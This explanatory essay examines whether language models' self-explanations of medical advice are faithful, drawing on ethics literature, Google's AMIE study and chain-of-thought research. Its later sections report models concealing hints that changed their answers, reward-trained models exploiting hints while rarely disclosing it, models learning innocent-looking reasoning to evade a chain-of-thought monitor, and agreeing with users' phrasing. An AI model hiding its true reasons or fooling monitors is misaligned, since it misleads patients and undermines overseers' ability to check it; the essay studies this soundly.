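# Can a language model say where its medical advice comes from and why it gave it?

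## What can be asked of a system that gives medical advice

A large language model is a computer program that produces text in reply to text. Patients and doctors now ask these programs medical questions, and the replies look much like a clinician's opinion, with a recommendation, some reasons for it, often a citation or two, and sometimes a remark about respecting the patient's wishes. Computer scientists, clinicians and ethicists disagree about how far anyone can rely on the reasons and citations, which is a separate question from whether the recommendation is right. Researchers use the term *self-explanation* for a model's own account, in words, of why it gave an answer. Madsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?*, warned that a convincing but wrong self-explanation can give people too much confidence in a model.

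In an invented case, an 82-year-old woman has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm that allows clots to form in the heart. A clot that travels to the brain causes a stroke. An anticoagulant, a drug that slows clotting, makes such a stroke less likely but serious bleeding more likely. She has also fallen four times this year, and a blow to the head is more dangerous for someone taking the drug because bleeding inside the skull is harder to stop. She types her history into a chatbot and asks what to do. The chatbot recommends the anticoagulant, cites a cardiology guideline, gives her age and stroke risk as the reasons, and adds that the decision is hers.

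She could reasonably ask four things about this reply.

- *Which source says this?* She wants to know whether the guideline exists and contains the claim that cites it. Anyone with the guideline open can check this citation support without knowing how the model works.
- *Did that source produce your answer?* The guideline might support the advice and still have had no part in it, if the model would have recommended the drug anyway and attached a suitable reference. What she is asking for here is the answer's provenance, meaning the documents that in fact shaped it.
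- *What in my case made the difference?* Perhaps her age settled the matter and the falls counted for nothing. Perhaps a model given the same history without the falls would have been much more emphatic.
- *Whose weighing of stroke against bleeding is this?* Trials can estimate how many strokes the drug prevents and how many bleeds it causes. They can't tell her how many bleeds she should accept to avoid one stroke.

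A satisfactory answer to one of these questions does not answer the others. She might find the exact sentence in the guideline and still not know whether her falls affected the advice.

### How a model produces an answer, and then a reason for it

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, the model calculates a probability for every token that could come next. Software picks one of the likely ones, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again. The advice to the woman is produced one token at a time until the model generates a marker that ends the reply.

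The calculation depends on billions of numbers called parameters, which developers set by training. They first train the model to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. Later stages adjust the parameters to favour replies that human raters or automated graders score highly. Guidelines on anticoagulants, trial reports and forum posts by worried relatives may all have affected the same parameters, and the model contains no record of which document contributed what. Many medical products therefore add retrieval, which searches for documents when a question is asked and gives the model passages to answer from. Both those passages and everything the model absorbed in training can then influence the reply.

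If the woman asks why, the software gives the model the whole conversation, including its recommendation and her new question, and the model continues the text as it did before. It would do the same if somebody had altered the earlier reply to advise *against* the drug. The conversation already includes her falls, her age and the danger of a bleed inside the skull, which is enough material for a fluent defence of advice the model had not given.

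Researchers disagree about how much access a model has to its own workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026), an opinion paper, argues that a model generates its explanation by the same process as its prediction and has no access to information about that process. This probably goes a little too far. In the usual design, the calculation for each new token can draw on intermediate results from earlier tokens, so traces of how the model reached its recommendation may be available when it generates the explanation. But the design doesn't guarantee that the explanation uses those traces. Training favours explanations that raters like, and raters usually can't tell whether an explanation accurately describes the computation. Still, there is some evidence that self-explanations are informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that they help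 predict what a model will answer in other cases.

Many current models write out reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. It might list the woman's age, estimate her yearly risk of stroke, consider the falls and then recommend the drug. The model generates later tokens from text that includes these steps, so the steps can shape the recommendation, unlike a post hoc explanation, which is produced after the decision. But they may not have shaped it. The chain of thought doesn't show the calculation behind each token, and the model may have been going to recommend the anticoagulant from the first line. Experimenters have steered models' answers with cues that the written reasoning never mentions.

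Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that asking for an explanation can change the decision. If the woman asks for advice with reasons and her neighbour, with an identical history, asks for a plain yes or no, the two may get different recommendations. In that case, the reasons given to the woman would do little to explain the neighbour's answer.

### Faithful, plausible and justified

An explanation is *faithful* if it names what actually produced the answer. It is *plausible* if a reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is faithful. Most of the technical literature uses these two terms. Medicine needs a third, *justification*, because a patient mainly wants to know whether to take the drug. A justification gives reasons that show a recommendation is good, whatever caused the model to make it.

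The woman's case shows how an explanation can have any one of these qualities and lack the rest. Suppose the deciding factor was her phrasing. She wrote "I should start the anticoagulant, shouldn't I?", and the model tends to agree with whatever a question proposes. An explanation that reported this would be faithful, but she would find it baffling from a medical adviser, and it would give her no reason to take the drug.

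A model might tell a patient that her renal clearance permits standard dosing with an acceptable haemorrhagic profile, when she has supplied no kidney test and the recommendation did not depend on one. She may well be impressed, but her doctor would notice the missing test at once. Herrewijnen and colleagues make the general point that technical vocabulary can convince a lay reader where a doctor recognises flawed reasoning or invented content, so anyone who calls an explanation plausible should say to whom.

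A model can justify its advice without persuading the patient or explaining why it gave the advice. It might give correct figures showing that, for a patient like her, the drug prevents more serious harm than it causes, even allowing for the falls. She might not believe them, because her sister died of a bleed while taking an anticoagulant. The figures would still be good reasons for the recommendation, even if the model would have written the same one had they shown the opposite.

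Faithfulness is the hardest of these qualities to test because medical benchmarks mostly score the text of a reply. In *A Rubric Landscape for Evaluating Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang, Ibrahim and Teo (2026) reviewed the instruments for scoring clinical reasoning and found that faithfulness was the most weakly covered of the six dimensions they considered. They point out that a reply can be complete and correct even if its stated reasoning did not cause the answer, and that scoring the text cannot reveal this. Testing for faithfulness requires someone to intervene and see what changes.

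A tester can intervene with a counterfactual, a version of the same case with one detail changed. If the model has told the woman that her age was decisive, the tester can change 82 to 62, leave everything else alone and ask again. Another method is ablation, which removes a piece of information, such as the retrieved guideline. Madsen and colleagues tested for this kind of consistency. If a model names certain words as important to its prediction, it should not be able to make the same prediction without them. For the models of early 2024, the results depended on the type of explanation, the model and the task. When the task was to judge whether a text was positive or negative, for instance, Llama 2 did best with counterfactual explanations and Mistral did best when it listed the words that mattered. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) later found larger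 models more faithful on a similar test.

These tests also have weaknesses. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that a model can answer the same question differently on two runs, and that removing a comma can change the output. A model may also fill a gap from general knowledge. If the woman's age is deleted, for example, it might still assume that someone with atrial fibrillation and repeated falls is old. Jiang and colleagues add that a change in the answer does not by itself prove that the original explanation was faithful. Like earlier work, they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree. This seems right for a recommendation with several causes, since an explanation might name two of them and miss a third.

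### The weighing of stroke against bleeding

Medical ethics has a standard vocabulary for the woman's last question, and models draw on it freely. The framework is *principlism*, which the philosophers Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics* in 1979. It has four principles:

- Autonomy: respect the decisions of a patient who is able to make them.
- Beneficence: act for the patient's good, which here means preventing a stroke.
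- Nonmaleficence: avoid causing harm, which here means a bleed brought on by the treatment.
- Justice: share the benefits, risks and costs of care fairly among patients.

Principlism doesn't rank its four principles in a fixed order. Beneficence favours the anticoagulant, nonmaleficence counts against it, and a doctor has to judge in each case which matters more. A reply could therefore mention all four principles accurately and still leave out how much weight each had, which is what the patient asked. Respecting her autonomy by leaving the decision to her doesn't remove the difficulty, because the model has already recommended one option and she may simply follow it.

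The weighing could have come from several places. The guideline's panel did some of it when they chose a threshold for treatment. The people who wrote the training text did some without meaning to. The developers and the clinicians they consult may have done some too. OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026) describes a network of more than 260 physicians in 60 countries who have reviewed over 700,000 example replies, and whose feedback informs the criteria the company uses to measure its models. In HealthBench, one of the company's evaluations, physicians write the criteria for each conversation, and each criterion carries a weight, which Jiang and colleagues note can be negative for harmful content. A physician who decides how many points a reply should lose for missing a bleeding warning has made a small ethical judgement, and thousands of these judgements may influence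 what a model advises.

A model's value priorities are the relative weights on ethical principles that best account for its choices. To infer them, researchers need the model's decisions across many cases in which the principles conflict, because a single reply does not reveal the weights.

### How many people ask, and what they see

The woman is older than the typical user. *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* (Kikuchi, Pasquini and Yam, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. In the survey, 34% of adults said they ever use chatbots for at least one of eight health purposes, compared with 17% of those aged 65 and over. A quarter of all adults had used one to work out what was causing symptoms, and 22% had used one to learn about treatments. Nearly all the users found the information at least somewhat helpful.

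KFF (2026), a health policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults turn to AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% in June 2024. In the same poll, 44% of adults had little or no confidence that they could tell true from false in what a chatbot told them about health. In a Gallup survey, 14% of recent users said that AI information or advice had led them to skip a visit to a healthcare provider in the past 30 days. In *Launching Health in ChatGPT* (2026), OpenAI says that more than 300 million people worldwide ask health-related questions each week, ranging from lab results to building a healthier routine.

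Doctors use these systems too. Over 80% of the 1,692 physicians in the American Medical Association's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026) use AI in their work, and nearly 40% use it to summarise research and standards of care. The largest set of figures concerns OpenEvidence, an AI platform that answers clinicians' questions. US clinicians, 952,008 of them, sent it about 271 million questions between January 2024 and June 2026, according to a study in the medical journal *JAMA* that Nonalgorithmic's *When the answer will be there* (2026) summarises. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence. A third of the physicians' questions were about treatment and management, like the anticoagulant question, and only about 14% were about diagnosis. Clinicians often asked about fields other than their own, where they are presumably least able to notice a bad reason. Such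 questions made up 35% of the total in some specialties and as much as 88% in others.

The information these products display helps with some of the woman's questions more than others. OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians* describes a product for licensed clinicians that bases its answers on medical sources and provides citations the user can open and check. Those citations help identify which source supports a statement, but they help less with her other questions. The French-language article *OpenEvidence* (2026) reports a warning from the *JAMA* editorial published with the study that a reference does not guarantee that the answer has interpreted it correctly or that it applies to the patient. A general guideline for atrial fibrillation might offer little guidance on someone who falls every three months. Some chatbots also show a summary of the chain of thought while hiding the original.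 A model writes that summary too, so the account the reader sees is one step further removed from the reasoning.

People tend to take one of three views of the explanations a language model gives for its medical advice. Some hold that a model which writes out its reasons, and answers any number of questions about them, already makes its advice more open than a doctor's. Others think the stated reasons are rationalisation, text that fits the answer but did not produce it. Others think explanations matter less than tested performance, and that a patient should first ask how often the system's advice turns out well for similar patients.

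## The view that stated reasoning makes AI advice more open than a doctor's

Critics often call medical AI a black box because it produces an answer without showing how it got there. Hazem Zohny, an ethicist at the University of Oxford, argues that models which reason in words weaken this complaint (*Are ‘AI doctors’ becoming more transparent than human ones?*, *Journal of Medical Ethics* blog, 2025). He thinks people have treated several kinds of transparency as one, and he doesn't claim that anyone can see inside such a model.

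Mechanistic transparency, in his terms, is insight into a system's architecture, training and internal processing. Data transparency concerns what the system learned from, and organisational transparency concerns who is responsible for it and how it fits into clinical work. He adds *reasoning transparency*, "the ability to communicate in natural language the steps, justifications, and considerations" behind an output.

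He compares mechanistic transparency to seeing inside a colleague's brain, and reasoning transparency to hearing the colleague explain a decision. That explanation may be partly post hoc, but others can still question it, dispute a step or adapt the conclusion. Likewise, if the chatbot's reasoning puts the yearly stroke risk of the woman with atrial fibrillation too high, she or her doctor can object to that figure.

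Zohny then compares the model with doctors. Much of a doctor's judgement depends on tacit expertise, mental shortcuts and fast intuition, which often work well but can't be fully explained afterwards. Patients accept this because they trust doctors' training, professional norms and willingness to explain when asked. A model can set out its steps every time and link them to guidelines, which Zohny thinks is in some ways "a more legible and auditable form of care". How well doctors know their own reasons is an empirical question, but his comparison doesn't depend on their being especially bad at it, because a model can write out a full argument for each recommendation and a busy doctor rarely does.

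### Google's AMIE system

Zohny's example is the Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer (AMIE), a research system. Palepu, Liévin and colleagues (2025) built it on Google's Gemini 1.5 models and describe it in *Towards Conversational AI for Disease Management*. It has two agents, which are language-model programs with different jobs. The dialogue agent chats with the patient and replies within seconds. Before each reply, it plans what to ask or say, writes a draft and revises it against a set of criteria. It also keeps a running summary of the patient's history and likely diagnoses from one visit to the next.

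The management reasoning agent writes the care plan, which takes about 80 seconds:

1. It searches 627 documents, most of them from NICE, the body that issues clinical guidance in the UK, and the rest from BMJ Best Practice, a reference tool for clinicians. It retrieves about six of them in full.
2. While the search runs, it writes four draft plans *without* seeing the guidelines.
3. It merges the drafts into a final plan with the guidelines in view. Software forces the output into a fixed order, in which the model analyses the patient, sets objectives, and then lists actions with citations.

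One sample plan is for an invented patient with an undiagnosed phaeochromocytoma, a hormone-producing tumour that can raise blood pressure. Ten of the plan's fourteen items have citations, including the order for the hormone tests. The advice to take paracetamol for the headaches has none, so Zohny slightly overstates the case when he says each of AMIE's conclusions refers to a clinical source.

The drafting step also makes it less certain that the guidelines produced the plan. An action could enter a draft from what the model learned in training and gain its citation only in the merging step. Palepu and colleagues contrast their method with tools that attach citations after the fact, and the merging step does draw on the guidelines, but they call tracing recommendations back to documents an open problem.

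To test the system, trained actors played patients in 100 invented scenarios across five specialties. Each actor had three visits by text chat with AMIE and the same three with one of 21 primary care physicians from Canada and India, who could search the same guidelines. Ten specialists rated the results. Neither they nor the actors knew which consultations were AMIE's. The table shows the share of cases in which the specialists rated the treatment recommendations favourably, with AMIE's figure first.

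| Treatment recommendations | Visit 1 | Visit 2 | Visit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In line with guidelines | 89% vs 75% | 91% vs 76% | 93% vs 81% |
| Supported by an explicit reference | 98% vs 86% | 100% vs 87% | 100% vs 88% |
| Sufficiently precise | 94% vs 67% | 90% vs 70% | 91% vs 70% |

The specialists also rated AMIE's whole plan appropriate more often at the first visit, by 88% to 74%, though the differences at later visits were not statistically significant. These figures are from the March 2025 paper. *Nature* published the research in June 2026, as Schaekermann (2026) announced for Google in *New research shows how AMIE, our medical AI, could help manage health*. Google's parent company funded the study.

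AMIE had some advantages on guideline alignment. The scenario writers based every case on a NICE guideline and a BMJ guideline, and the physicians did not practise in the UK. Palepu and colleagues also acknowledge that experienced clinicians depart from guidelines more often than novices do, so a lower score doesn't always mean worse care. They say their findings do not suggest that AMIE is ready for clinical use.

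The specialists judged the transcripts and a questionnaire that AMIE and the physicians filled in after each visit, but not the reasoning AMIE wrote while forming its plan. This is a further difficulty for Zohny's argument, because the study is good evidence that the plans were sound and easy to check but provides little evidence about whether the written reasoning made them more open.

Zohny also misdescribes two other figures. He reports that reviewers, asked which plan they would want for themselves or their family, chose AMIE's in 42% of cases and the physician's in 8%. In the paper, specialists and actors rated each consultation separately on aspects of care such as shared decision-making, and the researchers counted the higher score as a preference. Across 51 combinations of aspect, visit and type of rater, the median win rate was 42% for AMIE and 8% for the physicians, and the median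 tie rate was 50%.

Zohny also says that models that think out loud hallucinate, or invent content, far less often, at 0.7% compared with more than 5%. Palepu and colleagues report these rates for two general Google models, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 1.5 Flash, on a public leaderboard. Neither rate is AMIE's, and they compare a newer model with an older one rather than a model that reasons with one that doesn't. Palepu and colleagues report that AMIE invented content at a rate comparable to the physicians' and considerably lower than the rates in other studies.

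### Explanations that help without being exact

A model's account of its reasoning might be worth having even if it is only roughly right. The philosophers Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) defend this position in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, which the *Hastings Center Report* published in 2026. They write mostly about tools that explain another system from outside. For example, a saliency map marks the parts of an X-ray that most influenced the system's output, and LIME highlights the features of a case that mattered most to the result.

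They claim that such explanations have three benefits, even when the explanations only approximate the system's workings.

- *Better predictions of the system.* In one experiment, users who saw explanations were better at predicting how a model's output would change with its input. A doctor who can do this has some causal understanding of the system.
- *More accurate teams.* Radiologists working with AI and saliency maps were 4.7 percentage points more accurate at finding lung lesions than the AI alone. They were more likely to follow the system when it was right and overrule it when it was wrong.
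- *Help with justification.* An explanation gives a doctor some evidence for a decision, especially alongside information about the system's reliability, its known weaknesses and the people who built it.

Critics reply that an approximation can't provide real understanding. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin has argued that a perfectly faithful explanation would be identical to the original model, so any simpler explanation must be wrong somewhere. Hatherley and colleagues answer that scientists learn a great deal from idealised models that are literally false.

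They also concede that post hoc explanations can't reliably show when a system depends on a spurious correlation, and can make people defer to the system too readily. Their suggested remedies include making doctors wait 30 seconds, or record their own judgement, before seeing the recommendation. But they argue that human explanations are often biased too and that experts in medicine rely on them anyway, so they see no reason to hold machines to a higher standard.

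This last reply is weaker than it looks. As Zohny says, patients trust doctors partly for their training and professional norms, so they don't have to rely entirely on a doctor's explanation. Someone alone with a chatbot may have little besides its explanation to rely on.

The defence also doesn't transfer directly to a language model that explains itself. LIME fits a simple equation to the system's behaviour on cases close to the one being explained, so its explanation is based on what the system does. A language model's self-explanation isn't built from its behaviour in this way. To apply the defence to language models, Zohny's side needs separate evidence that self-explanations help people predict a model's advice. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* offers evidence of this kind.

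### A justification from a second system

Other ethicists would not require the explanation to describe the system at all. In *Three observations about justifying AI*, Muralidharan, Schaefer and Savulescu (2022) imagine a medical AI in which one algorithm makes the recommendation and a second writes a medical justification for it. They mention an existing system that does something similar for photographs of birds. One part identifies a western grebe, and the other cites its long white neck, pointed yellow beak and red eyes, though the first part may have used quite different features to identify it.

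They hope a doctor will recognise a bad justification and take it as a warning. They cite an algorithm that rated people with asthma as *less* likely to die of pneumonia. These patients did do better in the data, but only because hospitals had treated them more aggressively. If a second algorithm had generated a justification for giving them milder treatment, a doctor would probably have found it absurd and overruled the advice.

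They admit that medicine often lacks a good explanation for why a treatment works. Researchers understand little about why lithium stabilises mood, for example, and a doctor who rejected every treatment without a plausible mechanism would sometimes reject the best one.

The warning also depends on the second system failing to find a plausible argument for wrong advice. A fluent language model might write that people with asthma watch their breathing closely and seek help early. That sounds sensible, so the doctor might accept the bad advice.

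Muralidharan, Savulescu and Schaefer (2024), in *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)*, extend the proposal to the patient's values. In their main example, Alice has advanced cancer and months to live, and she wants to live until her granddaughter's birth in six months. An algorithm that maximises quality-adjusted life-years, a measure combining length and quality of life, recommends palliative care instead of chemotherapy. A second system, based on a language model, offers the possible justification that chemotherapy would add only six months and moderately reduce her quality of life. Her doctor checks this against medical knowledge. Alice answers that six months is exactly what she wants, and she chooses chemotherapy.

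On this view, Alice needs a valid argument for the recommendation, based on the facts and some set of values, so that she can check whether she shares those values. The algorithm need not have used that argument. An accurate report of its computation might even be less useful to her, since an algorithm can reach a good recommendation through bad reasoning.

### Does an account that people can challenge have to be faithful?

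The best argument that it doesn't matter whether a model's stated reasons produced its advice comes from *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026). It uses a distinction from philosophy between motivating reasons, which move someone to act, and normative reasons, which count in favour of the act. An appeal judge may suspect that the trial judge, a former prosecutor, favours the police, but still reviews whether the reasons in the written opinion are sound. Babic and colleagues want AI's reasons to be reviewed in the same way. They add that demanding reasons is a check on power, because even a false justification commits the decision-maker to a claim that others can examine.

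This view is largely right for a single recommendation. The woman's doctor can check the chatbot's claims about strokes and bleeds without knowing whether those claims produced the advice.

But a checkable argument doesn't protect Alice if the advice had a different basis. Earlier in the same paper, Muralidharan and colleagues suggest that an algorithm might recommend palliative care because it predicts that she will die before the birth even with chemotherapy. If that was the real basis, Alice has answered an argument that played no part in the advice, and she goes through chemotherapy for a birth she will probably not live to see. Her doctor could prevent this if he can estimate her survival as well as the algorithm can, but the reason to consult the algorithm is that it may predict better than he does.

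Faithfulness also matters when circumstances change. Hatherley and colleagues discuss a manager who cites lack of money when turning down a proposal but is really worried about losing influence. Lack of money may be a good reason to refuse, but the manager will still refuse if the money arrives. The woman has the same problem if a new scan or blood test lowers her estimated risk of stroke. She can work out how this affects the advice only if the advice depended on stroke risk.

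Factors left out of the stated reasons are hard to detect. Babic and colleagues imagine a system for allocating donor organs that is fair except that it lowers a patient's chances by a tenth for driving a red sports car. They use the example to argue that understanding a system can reduce trust in it, but it also shows a weakness in relying on justifications. The system could send each affected patient a letter giving a respectable medical reason and never mention the car. A patient could not detect this from one letter, though an auditor might by comparing thousands of decisions.

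Babic and colleagues would not accept a chatbot's own reasons as enough. They require a system to be reliable as well as justifiable, and they doubt that anyone should automate justification, because choosing between ethical principles is a human responsibility. Their argument therefore supports Zohny's claim that people can judge reasons without knowing how the model works internally, but it gives less support to letting the model supply those reasons.

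Zohny himself cites research by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, on cues that models use without acknowledging them. He accepts that some of AMIE's apparent deliberation may be a tidy justification written after the fact. He asks what kind of trust such a system would deserve and worries that readers will mistake fluency for competence.

Zohny concludes that AMIE's links to guidelines may deserve more weight than its appearance of careful thought, because readers can check the links. He adds that guidelines change, differ between settings and don't cover unusual patients. A woman of 82 who has fallen four times in a year may well be one of those patients. If the guideline doesn't settle what her falls mean for the decision, she has to rely on the model's own reasoning, which Zohny trusts less.

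## The view that stated reasoning is a rationalisation

Zohny treats the possibility that a model tidies up its reasons afterwards as a caveat, but other researchers make it their main point. They think a model often reaches an answer in one way and then writes reasons that suit it, so people should test those reasons before treating them as an explanation. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sets out this case and collects much of the evidence. In the best-known experiments, researchers push a model towards a particular answer and then check whether its reasoning mentions the push.

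### Planted cues

Miles Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023), using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They showed each model multiple-choice questions with answers, then gave it a new question to work through step by step. In the biased version, they reordered the options in the examples so that the correct one always had the same letter. The letter has nothing to do with the subject, so it should not have affected the model's answer to the new question.

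The models often picked the letter that the pattern favoured, and when that letter was wrong, they still wrote detailed arguments for it. Barez and colleagues report that accuracy fell by as much as 36% across a set of tasks, and that the written reasoning never mentioned the pattern.

Those two models wrote out their reasoning because the prompt asked them to. Developers have since built *reasoning models*, which they train to produce a long chain of thought before answering. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two of these in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), with questions from MMLU, a set of exam questions on many academic subjects, and GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The test had three steps:

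1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a different option.
3. If the model switches to that option, read its chain of thought to see whether it mentions using the hint.

The researchers used six kinds of hint. In one, the user said she thought the answer was A. In another, the conversation already contained a reply in which the model seemed to have chosen A. The others were a visual mark beside the right option in the examples, an answer in the data attached to the question, grading code that revealed the answer, and a message telling the model it had gained unauthorised access to the answer.

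Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed the hint in 25% of the cases where the hint had changed its answer, and DeepSeek-R1 did so in 39%. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) notes that the chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that disclosed it. A reader therefore can't assume that a long, careful-looking argument is complete.

These percentages show that a model can use something in the prompt and write pages of reasoning without mentioning it. They cover only cases in which a hint had changed the answer, and most questions contain no planted hint, so they don't mean that three-quarters of Claude's reasoning was false.

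Chen and colleagues also examined the effect of reinforcement learning, which here meant training the model by rewarding correct final answers. Disclosure improved at first but soon levelled off, according to *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026). Young reports that models trained instead to exploit hints for reward disclosed doing so less than 2% of the time.

Disclosure rates varied much more widely in later tests. Young tested 12 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, on 498 questions with the same six kinds of hint. Disclosure ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, a model from December 2025. Training method and model family predicted the rate better than model size did.

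Measured rates also depend on the method. James Chua and Owain Evans (2025) found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, 20 percentage points above Chen's figure for the same model. DeepSeek-V3, which lacked R1's reasoning training, mentioned them only 7% of the time. Young classified the same 10,276 answers in three ways and got overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. Researchers also dispute what the tests measure, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2026) argues that an unmentioned hint doesn't by itself prove a chain of thought unfaithful.

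Young found that the models disclosed hints least often when the hint was their own apparent earlier answer (35.5%) or the user's opinion (53.9%). Both kinds of hint are common in ordinary conversations. The woman with atrial fibrillation gives the model her opinion if she writes "I should start the anticoagulant, shouldn't I?", and she gives it its own earlier answer if she asks again in the same chat a week later.

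Young also searched for words acknowledging the hint and found them in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Young suggests that the models recognise the hint's influence and suppress mention of it in the answer. Another possible explanation is that a final answer usually condenses the reasoning and leaves out much of it. In either case, a patient who sees only the final answer misses most of the disclosures.

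### Reports on the models of 2026

Developers publish *system cards* describing how they tested a new model. In recent cards, they discuss written reasoning mainly in terms of *monitorability*, which is how well someone reading a model's chain of thought can detect what the model is doing, especially if it is misbehaving.

Anthropic describes the written reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 as a good reflection of what the model then does. Its next *System Card*, published in June 2026 for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, describes the reasoning text of Mythos 5 as somewhat denser and harder to interpret than that of earlier models. It also reports that Mythos 5 didn't always write down its reasoning about being graded.

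In September, OpenAI reported a sharper change in its card for GPT-6 Astra, "a substantial decrease" in monitorability compared with earlier models (quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*). OpenAI says its concern about evasion comes largely from tests in which it instructed the model to evade monitoring. The news site Forkast attributes the decline to *recurrent depth*, a design in which the model repeats parts of its internal computation before it writes, so less of the work appears as readable text.

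Patients should be careful about drawing conclusions from these reports, because Anthropic's finding about Opus 4.8 concerns whether the model's actions match its written reasoning. A chatbot could reason that it should recommend an anticoagulant, recommend one, and still have been swayed by the patient's phrasing. Even so, the reports give little support to the hope that written reasoning becomes more revealing with each new model. DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale shows that high disclosure is possible, but more capable models don't automatically disclose more.

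### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also examine a model's computation and compare it with the model's own explanation. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They built a second, more readable model that imitates much of Haiku's internal processing and has 30 million *features*, units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, such as Texas or pregnancy. For a given question, they traced which features influenced which others in producing the answer. They then suppressed some of those features in Haiku itself to see whether its answer changed as they expected from the trace.

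In the simplest case, researchers asked Haiku for 36 + 59. One path through the model estimated that the sum was somewhere near 92. Another worked out that the last digit was 5, because 6 plus 9 ends in 5, and together the two paths gave 95. Asked how it had got the answer, the model said it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. Children learn that method at school, but the trace of the model's computation in the same conversation showed the two paths instead.

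Lindsey and colleagues think the model learns to add and to explain addition separately. Training adjusts its parameters until its sums come out right, while its explanations imitate those in its training text, which people wrote about their own methods.

In a second case, Haiku wrote out its steps before answering. The researchers asked it to multiply the cosine of 23,423 by 5, though it can't calculate that cosine directly. When the user claimed to have worked the problem out by hand and got 4, the model wrote that the cosine was about 0.8. The trace showed that it had divided 4 by 5 to get a figure that would produce the user's answer. When the researchers changed the suggested answer, the model's working changed to match. On an easier problem, the square root of 0.64, it did the calculation and reached the right answer whatever the user suggested.

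The researchers also asked the model about a 32-year-old woman, 30 weeks pregnant, with severe pain in the upper right abdomen, a mild headache, nausea, blood pressure of 162/98 and slightly raised liver enzymes. When asked which one other symptom to check for, the model suggested visual disturbances. The question never mentioned preeclampsia, a dangerous disorder of pregnancy that involves high blood pressure, but features for it were active inside the model. Features for gallbladder and bile duct disorders were active too. When the researchers suppressed the preeclampsia features, the model's most likely suggestion became decreased appetite, a common symptom of gallbladder and bile duct disorders.

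This is good evidence that an unstated diagnosis helped to produce the reply. The model later named preeclampsia in its rationale, so this isn't an example of an unfaithful explanation, and it gives some support to Zohny's view. But the trace also showed that pregnancy contributed by far the most to the preeclampsia features, followed by blood pressure and then the other findings. In its rationale, the model wrote only that "this presentation" strongly suggested the diagnosis.

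In another medical case, Lindsey and colleagues could not tell from the trace whether the model's stated reasons were the real ones. A 45-year-old man was tired and breathless, and his ankles swelled by evening. The model suggested asking about chest pain, explaining that it could indicate a heart attack and would make the case more urgent. The model's features for heart failure received input from the swollen ankles and the breathlessness, but its features for acute coronary syndrome, a group of conditions that includes heart attacks, received only weak input from the symptoms. The model may have been comparing the two diagnoses, or the danger of a heart attack may have influenced its suggestion.

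Inspection of this kind can show that a particular concept inside a model affects a particular answer, but it can't show that nothing else does. The researchers got satisfying insight from about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even in the successes they published, they say they captured a small fraction of what the model was doing. Their method doesn't explain why a model attends to one part of a prompt rather than another, so they couldn't say why Haiku used the user's answer to the cosine problem. The main medical case had textbook symptoms and an obvious leading diagnosis. Because the published examples were selected successes, they can't be used to estimate how often a model's explanations are faithful.

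### Why the reasons and the computation diverge

One cause is that training rewards correct answers and replies that people like, not accurate self-description. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that when an ordinary model is prompted to reason aloud, training has pushed that reasoning to look helpful and harmless, as it has everything else the model writes.

Rewarding better-looking reasoning can make the problem worse. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues (2025) in which the reward depended partly on a monitor that read the chain of thought. The models learned to write innocent-looking reasoning while continuing harmful strategies. Sree Harsha Tanneru and colleagues (2024) tried to train for faithfulness itself by penalising inconsistencies. This partly worked, but on complex problems the models often went back to giving plausible reasons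 that had not caused the answer.

*Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* offers a less sinister hypothesis. Statements in a chain of thought generally help the model reach an answer, and mentioning a hint may not help, so the model leaves it out. On this account, the hint may nudge the steps as the model writes them, so the reasoning often isn't made up after the decision. If the woman's phrasing favours the anticoagulant, the model might dwell on her risk of stroke and pass quickly over her falls. Every sentence could be true, and a reader still couldn't see what had influenced the discussion.

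Another cause is that text presents one step after another, while a language model does much of its processing in parallel. Barez and colleagues give the example of 24 ÷ 3. The written reasoning might describe working out how many times 3 goes into 24, while different parts of the model simultaneously retrieve a memorised answer, recognise the multiplication table for 8 and compute the division. A single narrative can describe at most one of these routes. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence comes mainly from smaller models, such as Llama-2 7B, but expect the mismatch to persist in larger ones.

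This better explains why a model's stated reasons are incomplete than why they might be wrong. Any short explanation leaves things out, and Barez and colleagues don't require a chain of thought to include every internal calculation. Haiku's description of the school method is a more serious failure, because the trace showed that it used a different one.

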